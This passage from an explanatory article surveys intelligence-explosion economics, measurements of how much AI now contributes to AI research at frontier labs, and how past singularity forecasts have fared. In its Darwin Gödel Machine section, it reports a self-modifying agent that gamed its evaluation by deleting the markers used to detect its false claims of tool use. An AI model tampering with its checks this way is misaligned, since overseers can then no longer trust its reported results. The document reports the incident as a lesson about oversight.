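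Bostrom had other reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Once people had emulated one human brain, they could quickly simplify it to run faster, or emulate other brains. A machine that could read might also absorb the contents of a library. Thorstad accepts that such improvements might come quickly at first, but he sees no reason to think they would continue long enough. Bostrom also suggested that one clever insight might produce a superintelligence in a single leap, but Thorstad considers this a hope without evidence.

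Thorstad is right that neither defence shows that growth would keep accelerating. But his argument does not show that *r* is below 1, since diminishing returns are compatible with any finite value of *r*.

Yudkowsky had already called for this kind of measurement in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He described the central problem as one of "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much better minds get when people or machines put more computing power or better algorithms into designing them, and whether those minds can produce another round of improvement. Part of the evidence he considered was the growth of human ancestors' brains, which became about three times larger within a few million years. Brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection would probably have stopped enlarging them if the benefits had fallen off sharply. This suggests that larger brains kept bringing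 benefits between apes and people. But those brains were not redesigning themselves, so the example has no feedback loop. Yudkowsky did not claim to have settled the matter, and asked people on every side to write down their assumed returns so that others could check them against history.

### Estimates of the returns to research

To estimate *r*, researchers compare how fast software improved in some field with how fast research on it grew. Across algorithms of all kinds, the median kind became about 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by around 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives a rough estimate of 4. Eth and Davidson tell readers to take this number "with an especially large grain of salt", since most programmers do not invent algorithms.

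Epoch made more careful estimates for several fields, which Eth and Davidson collected. The last column of this table applies the growth model to each estimate, as if AI systems did all the research in that field:

| Field | Central estimate of *r* | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 19% longer |
| Linear programming (a method of finding the best plan under constraints) | 1.1 | 6% shorter |
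| Image recognition | 1.4 | 18% shorter |
| Learning by trial and error from less data | 1.6 | 23% shorter |
| Solving logic puzzles of a standard kind | 3.5 | 39% shorter |

Most of these estimates are above 1, but they are very uncertain. The one for image recognition could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.4, and Eth and Davidson consider it the most relevant of the five to modern AI.

Eth and Davidson then adjust for things the estimates omit. Epoch measured the computing power needed to train a system to a fixed standard. Developers also improve systems after the main training, for example by fine-tuning them or giving them tools, and these gains multiply the others. The estimates also largely leave out new abilities, which matter more to users than cheaper versions of old ones. Eth and Davidson think each adjustment might double *r*, and settle on a best guess of about 1 to 4. They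 judged the size of these doublings rather than measuring it, and without them the case for an explosion would be much weaker.

Ho and Whitfill explain why even the measured part is unreliable. Epoch estimated the amount of research in a field by counting its published papers, but ideas cross from one field to another. For example, language models use "residual connections", an idea that draws heavily on research on images, and a count of papers about language omits that research. If the omitted work grew more slowly than the counted work, as may have happened in universities, the true *r* is higher than the estimate. The data on software are also weak because they give only an average rate of progress over many years, which cannot show whether progress sped up or slowed down.

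Other studies may not be fully independent evidence. A second Forethought paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), also models how much AI systems doing research would initially speed up progress and how far software is from its limits. Like Eth and Davidson's work, it relies heavily on 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues. A reader on the online forum LessWrong complained that half the inputs to one of the paper's estimates were guesses from five people at AI laboratories.

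### Whether experiments need more computing power

All of these estimates come from a period when computing power was growing quickly. If software improved mainly because that growth let researchers run more and larger experiments, progress might slow sharply once the stock of chips stopped growing, no matter how many AI researchers there were.

Ho and Whitfill quantify this worry using data from OpenAI after it released ChatGPT in late 2022. The company's computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while estimates suggest that AI software became about three times as efficient each year. Companies spend roughly two-thirds of their research money on computing and one-third on people, so Ho and Whitfill weight the two inputs in those proportions and get an *r* just below 1.

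They then suppose that AI systems replace the people while computing power stays fixed. With those weights, multiplying the number of researchers by 1,000 raises research effort only tenfold, because 1,000 to the power of one-third is 10. The same exponent cuts the effective returns to a third, which brings all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates below 1. An explosion would then require an *r* above 3. If experiments are so essential that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra chips, no value of *r* would be high enough.

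Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need. If researchers can train a system of a given ability with half the computing power, they can run twice as many experiments on such systems. If the number of experiments grows as fast as the number of researchers, the bottleneck disappears. AI researchers might also design experiments more carefully, stop them as soon as the result is clear, and concentrate on improvements that need little computing, such as better tools for existing models.

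The dispute therefore depends largely on whether researchers can use small experiments to predict what will work in large systems. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But predicting the performance of a known method is easier than finding a new one, and some methods may have an advantage only in large systems.

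*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence that progress in algorithms may depend on growing computing power. One study estimates that training efficiency improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest language models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If better algorithms work only with more computing power, researchers with a fixed stock of chips will eventually get nothing from them. Another possible explanation, which favours an intelligence explosion, is that researchers looked for methods that suit large systems because they expected to have larger ones. With a fixed stock of chips, they might have found methods better suited to those chips, as university researchers often have to do.

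Training time is another constraint, because a leading model can take months to train. If each generation took three months to train, there could be at most four generations a year. Eth and Davidson answer that developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If training became 30 times more efficient, developers could finish it in a third of the time and still put ten times as much effective computing into the new model. Eth and Davidson expect training time to delay an explosion but not prevent it.

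After allowing for a fixed stock of chips, Eth and Davidson lower their best guess for *r* from 1–4 to 0.5–2. An *r* of 0.5 gives the slow growth in the earlier example, and an *r* of 2 gives an explosion.

Existing data may not narrow this range much. Cunningham and colleagues report inconclusive results from one attempt to measure how well researchers can substitute for computing power, based on how companies responded to changes in relative prices. Ho and Whitfill suggest experiments that randomly give some teams more computing power than others and compare what they discover. A cheaper approach would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

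### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

Eth and Davidson ask what would happen after AI systems had taken over all the research. Nine researchers led by Tom Cunningham of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ask whether the feedback is already strong enough for progress to speed up by itself. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue even if outside inputs, such as human researchers or computing power for training, stopped growing. Progress could therefore be accelerating today without meeting the definition, if the cause were companies buying more chips.

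Their method is to draw AI progress as a diagram in which arrows lead from each input to what it helps produce. Better algorithms make models more capable, for instance, and more capable models help people find better algorithms. Each arrow has an elasticity, the percentage by which the output rises when the input rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities around a loop gives the loop's strength. For their estimate, Cunningham and colleagues combine people, AI systems and experiments into a single quantity of research effort. Progress then accelerates by itself if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

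(returns to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to better algorithms) > 1.

They set the returns to research, which play the same part as *r*, to 1 because algorithms became about three times as efficient each year and they assume that research effort also tripled. They define capability as *e* raised to the power of a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Comparing models' scores with the computing power used to train them gives a response of about 6.5. This assumes that better algorithms help as much as an equal increase in computing power would.

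Nobody has measured how research effort responds to capability, so Cunningham and colleagues calculate how large the response would have to be for self-improvement to accelerate. Each extra point on the index would have to raise research effort by more than about 15% (1/6.5). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research more than about 15% more productive.

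Cunningham and colleagues then make a rough comparison with what has happened. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped programmers at all. Anthropic's engineers have since claimed in a survey that AI makes them about four times as productive, though Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely too high. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, which makes the product of the three numbers about 0.56, a little over half of what a self-sustaining acceleration requires. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

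They conclude that the feedback is not currently strong enough but seems to be getting stronger. An average over 16 points could also hide a recent change. If all of the gain had come in the last eight points, the recent figure would be about 19% a point, which is above the threshold.

The result is also sensitive to the assumed rate of progress in algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, covering every stage of development, that puts the rate at tenfold a year instead of threefold. If only that figure changed, the returns to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% from the engineers' survey. But research effort has probably grown faster than threefold recently, which would lower the returns. In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), a research note on an earlier version of the work, two of the nine researchers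 call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The calculation also leaves out revenue. More capable models bring in more money, which pays for more chips and data, and these make the next models more capable. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their theory but not in their estimate, partly because they expect it to work more slowly. The loop would bring self-sustaining acceleration closer, unless limits on power, capital or public tolerance of data centres stopped it first.

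An acceleration might also be short. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, research can at most double how well it uses that chip. In an experiment at METR, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found easy improvements at first, but their progress roughly stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars per attempt, while people continued to get results from further spending. Agents that quickly exhaust the easy ideas would produce a brief burst of progress rather than an intelligence explosion.

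Faster progress in AI research would not necessarily spread to everything else, either. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, an acceleration limited to tasks with quick and reliable tests is more likely than a general one. A system that excelled only at such tasks could still set off a wider acceleration, for instance by discovering a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

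## How much AI systems now contribute to building AI

The loop that Good described needs machines to choose which improvement to try, write the code and run the experiments that test it, and judge whether the result is good enough to go into the next machine, all without people. In *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark use "recursive self-improvement" only for this complete loop, and say that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has not reached it. A system that does part of the work can still speed up research a great deal, but the pace then depends on the people who do the rest.

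### Systems that improved their own tools

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is a selection amplifier in Ashby's sense. Google's Gemini language models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dated from 1969. It also made a frequently used routine in Gemini's own training code run 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

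A model had therefore helped to speed up the training of its successors. But the routine took up only about a twentieth of the training time, so even a large improvement to it shortened training only slightly. People also chose the problems, wrote the evaluators and decided which results to use. AlphaEvolve can work only on problems for which someone can write an automatic test.

Researchers at the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI went further that month with the Darwin Gödel Machine, a programming agent that rewrites its own code. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea of a machine that changes itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are rarely available in practice, so the researchers used tests instead. The system picks an agent from an archive, has it study its own failures and propose a change to itself, and tries the new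 version on a set of programming tasks. Versions that still work go into the archive, including some that score worse than their parents, because a poor version sometimes leads to a good one later.

After 80 rounds, the agent's score on SWE-bench, a test that uses real software bugs, had risen from 20% to 50%. It had given itself better tools for editing files and had begun to generate several solutions and choose among them. The underlying language model did not change, and the researchers also kept the tests and the rule for choosing which versions of the agent to build on the same throughout.

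One run showed why someone has to keep the agent from tampering with its test. The researchers asked the agent to stop falsely claiming that it had used tools. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers they used to detect these claims.

### Writing code

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The figure is the share of lines added to Anthropic's production code that it can trace to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have publicly said 90% or more, but they were also counting scripts and experimental code. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded about seven months later that this was not yet true even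 at Anthropic.

The share of lines Claude writes is also a poor measure of its share of the work. An engineer may spend a morning deciding what a program should do and a minute asking Claude to write it. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Programmers who can get code with almost no effort will ask for more of it, including code they would not have bothered to write themselves. Some of this extra work is valuable. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them.

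### Running experiments

Anthropic gives each new model the same test of experimental work. The model must make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible while passing fixed correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

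Claude is therefore far better at this task than a skilled person working for a day. But the size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the original code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speedup of real training. Anthropic's engineers have already tuned the code for their largest models, so it has much less waste to remove.

In another experiment, Anthropic left more of the decisions to AI. It gave a group of Claude agents the question that Burns and colleagues had studied at OpenAI, whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran the tests, and shared their findings. Two human researchers had recovered about 23% of the performance gap between the weak model and the strong one at its best. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined run time and about $18,000 of computing. However, the method did not transfer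 cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. People had also chosen the question and written the scoring rules, so the agents always had a definition of success.

### Setting direction

A machine's ability to decide what is worth investigating is much harder to test. Anthropic looked for moments in its researchers' work when someone had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude everything up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen the better next step. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the 129 comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

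These results are weak evidence of whether the models or the people have better judgement, because Anthropic picked moments when the person had chosen badly. On 127 other moments, when the person had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. If a researcher's decisions were split evenly between good and bad choices, a model with these scores would win about 42% of the time. The improvement from one model to the next is better evidence, since both models faced the same moments.

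OpenAI's records point to the same weakness. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) sorts the work of the company's agents into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing, and communicating the results. Agents did more of every kind of work in August than in January, but high-level planning was still a minimal part of their output. This may partly reflect habit, because researchers may not hand over decisions that an agent could make well. Even so, people were still making nearly all the high-level planning decisions.

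Kirgis and colleagues allowed agents more freedom in an independent test, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers, so the model could not have seen published answers in training. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. Two papers are a small sample, and the judges had their own answers to compare with. Even so, the test comes closer to Good's loop than a speed test does, because success depended on an expert's opinion of the research rather than on a score the agents could check as they worked.

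### What the companies' overall measures count

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index meant to cover its AI research as a whole. The company proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that other developers report similar figures. The index rates work on a scale that Epoch AI devised and Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*. At level 0, AI plays no part in a task. At level 3, AI does large pieces of the work under close human direction. At level 4, where AI "leads", it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, no person is involved. By August, 26% of the work was at level 4, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% was at level 3 or above.

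None of the work was at level 5, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* says would require a system to notice a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use without human help. The change in six months is large, but the index is a prototype that Anthropic compiled from internal documents and Slack messages, using its own models to rate the tasks. In Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to assess AI's work is risky. People still have to set the task and check the result at level 4, so having a quarter of the work at that level does not mean they have a quarter less work to do.

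OpenAI announced in the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. The ratio includes time agents spend on bad ideas as well as good ones.

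Success rates are more informative. OpenAI reports that they generally rose between January and July for tasks whose outcome it could establish. But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol in June do not resolve this disagreement, because METR did not consider its estimates of how long a task the model could complete to be robust.

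### Why large gains on some tasks become small gains overall

If part of a job becomes much faster and the rest does not, the slow part soon takes up nearly all the time. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. When a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. As an illustration, suppose that a project takes 100 hours and that AI makes half of it 52 times faster, the figure from Anthropic's test. Those 50 hours shrink to just under one, but the other 50 remain, so the project is only about 1.96 times faster. If AI speeds up 80% of the work by the same amount, the project is about 4.6 times faster. Even an infinite speedup would raise these figures only to 2 and 5.

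As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review became the bottleneck, and the company now has Claude review proposed changes as well. Anthropic found that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. They make review faster, but someone still has to find the bugs Claude misses.

The slow part of the work can also shrink. Favaro and Clark argue that AI rarely advances through brilliant new ideas and that most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Claude is good at this kind of work. If setting direction is only 5% of research and AI makes everything else 52 times faster, research as a whole becomes almost 15 times faster, even if machines never learn to choose a good problem. This argument depends on the 5% figure, which nobody has measured. It also leaves out limits on computing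 power, such as experiments that occupy thousands of chips for a week no matter who designed them.

The formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of tasks. When experiments become easy to set up, researchers may get around some of the limit by trying ten ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to try. That works better for small experiments than for training a leading model.

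### How much faster progress has become

Measures of individual tasks cannot settle how much AI has sped up research as a whole, and surveys of staff are not much better. METR (2026) criticised one such survey in its May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report. It thought the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, its coarse questions and the way it framed them, and because earlier research had shown that people are bad at judging such speedups.

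Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document published with the model in September, reported no sustained doubling of progress due to AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic still estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in the card.

METR then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

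METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though METR considered that figure very uncertain. If the figure is right, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. This is compatible with the Opus 5.5 card, which denied only that AI had doubled the pace.

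In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model gave a much higher figure, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because people had answered with little thought and partly because a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the company. Amdahl's law shows how both figures could be right. If AI made 52% of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the whole would be 1.9 times faster. The 52% is only illustrative, since nobody knows the true share.

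The estimate could be wrong in either direction. The index may exaggerate the improvement because its tasks are easy to check, and developers can most easily train models to do such tasks. The comparison may also overstate the past year's speedup if progress before October 2025 was unusually slow. METR's wider range for the speedup, which allows for such doubts, is 1.3 to 3 times.

Outsiders also have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the assessment, and METR says that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing what drives the speedup might give others "a road map" for going faster.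 METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models. It criticised Anthropic, saying that the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

### Two readings of the evidence

Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026 that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry", and called on developers to slow down. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had given a similar warning a few days earlier. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki asked companies to slow down voluntarily and wanted mandatory safety rules. Also that month, a paper by 22 researchers cited tentative extrapolations in which AI systems take over months-long research projects by 2028.

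These people see more of the evidence than outsiders do. They also benefit if their companies look advanced, although a call to slow down would not usually attract investors. Amodei's claim is correct if recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help people build better AI systems, which then help more. By the stricter definition his company had published in June, recursive self-improvement had not started, because people still chose the goals and made the final decisions.

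One can accept METR's numbers and still doubt that an explosion is near. METR's interviews suggested that research at Anthropic advances mainly with AI as an assistant, and that AI working alone contributes much less, though there were signs that this would soon change. Well before METR's assessment, experts disagreed about what such evidence meant. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) note in *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop, that AI systems had become integral to research at the leading companies, but that only some observers took this as a sign that full automation was coming.

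The disagreement is partly about what a doubling of the pace implies. A doubling leads to an explosion only if each generation of models raises the pace again, the condition that Cunningham and colleagues tried to express as a threshold. Comparing one year with the period before it cannot show whether the increase is a one-time step or the first of several.

Mowshowitz says that a naive extrapolation from METR's results puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR gave him some support, since it saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next twelve months. But it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment and had little confidence in this conclusion. Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind it, so outsiders can't check whether METR considered the obstacle that matters most for Good's loop, that a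 machine may be unable to judge what research is worth doing.

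## How singularity advocates set their dates and how the dates have fared

People have been predicting superhuman machines for more than sixty years, and some of the early dates have passed. Readers can judge these forecasts only by their exact wording, because advocates have attached dates to quite different events, from a computer passing a conversation test to human brains merging with machines.

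### Good, Vinge and Bostrom

Good wrote in 1965 that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He did not derive the date from a trend. No machine came close to meeting his definition by 2000, though one miss doesn't refute a forecast that only called the event more likely than not.

Vinge wrote in 1993 that people would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, basing his forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the past thirty years, so Vinge added calendar dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty-year forecast failed, since 2023 passed without a machine more intelligent than people in general, but the range ending in 2030 is still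 open.

Vinge expected a runaway faster than any earlier technical revolution, and that has not happened. Whether superhuman intelligence has arrived is more arguable, because he also counted computer networks and people working closely with computers as possible forms of it. He thought that someone with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. A generous reader could say that a scientist with a modern language model counts as superhuman in this sense.

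He admitted that people knew little about the hardware a mind needs. At a workshop in 1992, some participants thought the largest computers had at least a thousandth of the human brain's computing power. Most thought computers would match the brain in ten to forty years. Others suspected that single neurons compute far more than people assumed, in which case the computers might have been ten billion times too weak. If computing power doubles every 18 months, closing a thousandfold gap takes 15 years and closing a ten-billionfold gap takes 50.

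In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1997) also combined estimates of the brain's processing power with a projection of hardware progress. He made a case that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of this century, so his forecast remains open until 2033.

### Moravec's changing estimates

Moravec's *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) describes how his dates changed over thirty years. In 1974 he compared switching in the brain with switching in circuits and estimated that matching the brain would take about a trillion operations a second. The computers available to AI researchers managed about a million. He thought an Apollo-scale project could close the gap in ten years by connecting a million chips. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, written in 1978, he still thought human equivalence possible "perhaps by the next decade". Nobody funded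 such a project, and by the end of the 1970s he estimated that a supercomputer with enough power was twenty years away.

Moravec later based his estimate on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he reasoned that a retina detects edges and motion at a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer would need a billion instructions a second to match a retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take 100 trillion instructions a second. He predicted that home computers would reach this speed before 2030.

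Moravec checked his estimate of the human brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the chess computer that had about a thirtieth of that power when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. He found it plausible that Kasparov's brain was about a thirtieth as efficient at chess as a purpose-built machine of the same power. The check is weak because he had no independent measure of Kasparov's efficiency.

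Between the mid-1980s and 1998, Moravec raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold and lowered the price of the computer he expected to match it from $10,000 to $1,000. His forecast therefore required a hundred times more computing power per dollar, but his date stayed at about 2030 because the price of computing had begun to fall faster.

Moravec's hardware forecast has held up well. By Kurzweil's count, $1,000 bought about 135 trillion calculations a second by 2023, though calculations and instructions are not exactly the same. Moravec was less accurate about how people would use the hardware. He thought that nobody would tie up a supercomputer to imitate one person when human labour was so cheap, and that AI would have to wait for affordable machines. Companies now fill data centres with chips for AI. They can afford to because one trained model serves millions of users.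 Moravec described this advantage when he wrote that robots could copy what a large factory computer had learned.

Moravec also predicted that machines would overtake the last human strengths, such as physical skill and social interaction, within another half century. That forecast runs until about 2048. He blamed AI's slow start on researchers' weak computers, which had hardly improved between 1960 and 1990. In their exchange (Hanson and Moravec, 1998), Hanson asked whose computer mattered. If it was the typical researcher's, he argued, one could speed up progress by firing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest.

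### Kurzweil's calculation

Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) turned this kind of reasoning into an explicit formula. He estimated that a human brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations a second per connection. He then plotted how much computing speed $1,000 would buy, using data from 49 twentieth-century calculating machines. That speed doubled every three years before 1950 and every two years from then until 1966, and it was doubling every year by the time he wrote.

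Kurzweil explained the acceleration with a simple model. Computing power rises in proportion to knowledge of how to build computers, and that knowledge grows in proportion to the computing power in use. This feedback alone gives exponential growth. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the rate of growth itself grows. He fitted the record with a curve of this kind, where *S* is the number of calculations a second that $1,000 buys:

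log₁₀ *S* = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

For 2023 the formula gives about 10¹⁶, so Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy the power of a human brain in about that year.

Kurzweil's date does not depend much on his estimate for the brain. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, he put the brain at 10¹⁶ calculations per second but calculated that simulating every connection in detail would take 10¹⁹. Using the higher figure delays the date on his curve by less than nine years, to 2031 or 2032. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, so it would delay the date by ten years if computing power doubled every year and by twenty if it doubled every two years.

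The rate of growth affects the date much more. In 2001 the formula put $1,000 of computing about 22 doublings short of a brain. A $1,000 computer would therefore match a brain in 2023 if each doubling takes one year, or in 2045 if each takes two.

Computing got cheaper quickly, but more slowly than Kurzweil's formula implied. In Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he says that a dollar now buys 135 billion calculations a second. At that rate $1,000 buys 1.35 × 10¹⁴, about 75 times less than he had forecast for 2023 and roughly what his formula gave for 2017. Part of the gap may come from what he counted, because his 2001 projection assumed that the calculations needed to imitate a brain would be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones.

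Kurzweil also reports in *The Singularity is Nearer* that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005. This is about 13.5 doublings in some 18 years, or one every 16 months, while the formula required nearly 18 doublings. Computing per dollar therefore kept growing exponentially, but without the acceleration Kurzweil had included in his formula. In 2001 he stressed that his graph curved upwards even on a logarithmic scale, but in the 2024 interview he called it "an absolutely straight line".

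Two of his shorter-term forecasts have failed. Computerwoche lists his predictions that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations a second in 2020 and that computers would simulate the entire human brain in 2025. Nobody has yet built a simulation that does what a human brain does.

### What Kurzweil predicted for 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil has kept 2029 as his date for human-level AI since 1999. His original timetable left six years between affordable hardware and human-level machines, which gave him some room for slower progress in hardware. In the 2024 interview he said that human-level performance needed about a trillion calculations a second. If he meant per dollar, which he didn't make clear, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁵ calculations a second, a tenth of his 2005 estimate for the brain.

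Kurzweil has described the 2029 event in two ways, one of which is that a computer will pass the Turing test. He has a public bet on this with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under which judges will interview each candidate for two hours. The forecast looks on course. Jones and Bergen reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) that people in five-minute conversations picked GPT-4.5 over the actual person as the human 73% of the time. A two-hour interview with a determined judge would be much harder to pass.

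*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes the other description, that an AI will be able to "do everything that any human being can do". Taken literally, this includes plumbing, surgery and original mathematics. This prediction is still unresolved, with about three years left, and is much less certain than the conversation test.

Kurzweil reached 2045 by a separate calculation, which AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs from the book. He assumed that by 2030 people would spend a trillion dollars a year on computing, or a billion times $1,000. In the early 2030s each $1,000 would buy at least 10¹⁷ calculations a second, so the computing capacity produced in a year would be 10²⁶ calculations a second, about the capacity of all human brains together. By the mid-2040s each $1,000 would buy 10²⁶, and a year's production would have a billion times the capacity of humanity.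 Kurzweil considered this change profound enough to call the singularity.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, objects that Kurzweil gives no reason why a billion should be the threshold. If machines match the whole of humanity in the early 2030s, the great disruption might come then. His curve doesn't settle the date, because it never reaches infinity and has no special point in 2045. The appendix to the same book gives 2049 as the year when $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations a second, a few years later than his calculation requires.

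Kurzweil has kept his date of 2045 but changed what he expects to happen then. In 2005 he expected people to multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. In the 2024 book, he expects them to add "millions of times" the computing power of their brains, mainly by connecting to computers in the cloud. The publisher's description says that AI will become superintelligent during the 2030s, which puts Kurzweil's date for an intelligence explosion, as Good defined it, nearer 2035 than 2045. The forecasts for the 2030s and for 2045 are both still untested.

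### Software and the complexity brake

Kurzweil recognised that powerful hardware was "necessary but not sufficient". He was right. The fastest supercomputers had passed his estimate of the brain's computing power by 2013, but nobody had a program that could make them think like a person. He expected the software to come mainly from copying the brain's design. He argued that scanners were improving exponentially and predicted that by 2030 tiny robots in the blood vessels would record the brain from the inside. AI Impacts points out that he never worked out, in years, how the pace of this research compared with that of hardware, so he had no basis for saying that the software would be ready in time.

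Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed this part of the forecast in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They argued that human-level software requires a scientific understanding of how people think, and that this understanding doesn't grow exponentially. The more closely researchers study a natural system, the more special cases they find and the more complicated their theories become. They called this the complexity brake, and expected that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

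Kurzweil replied that the brain's design cannot be as complicated as it looks, because it has to fit into the genome. By his calculation, the genome comes to about 50 million bytes once repetitions are removed, and only about half of that concerns the brain. This limits the length of the instructions for building a brain, but short instructions may still be very hard to work out. An adult brain also contains what it has learned over its lifetime, which is not in the genome.

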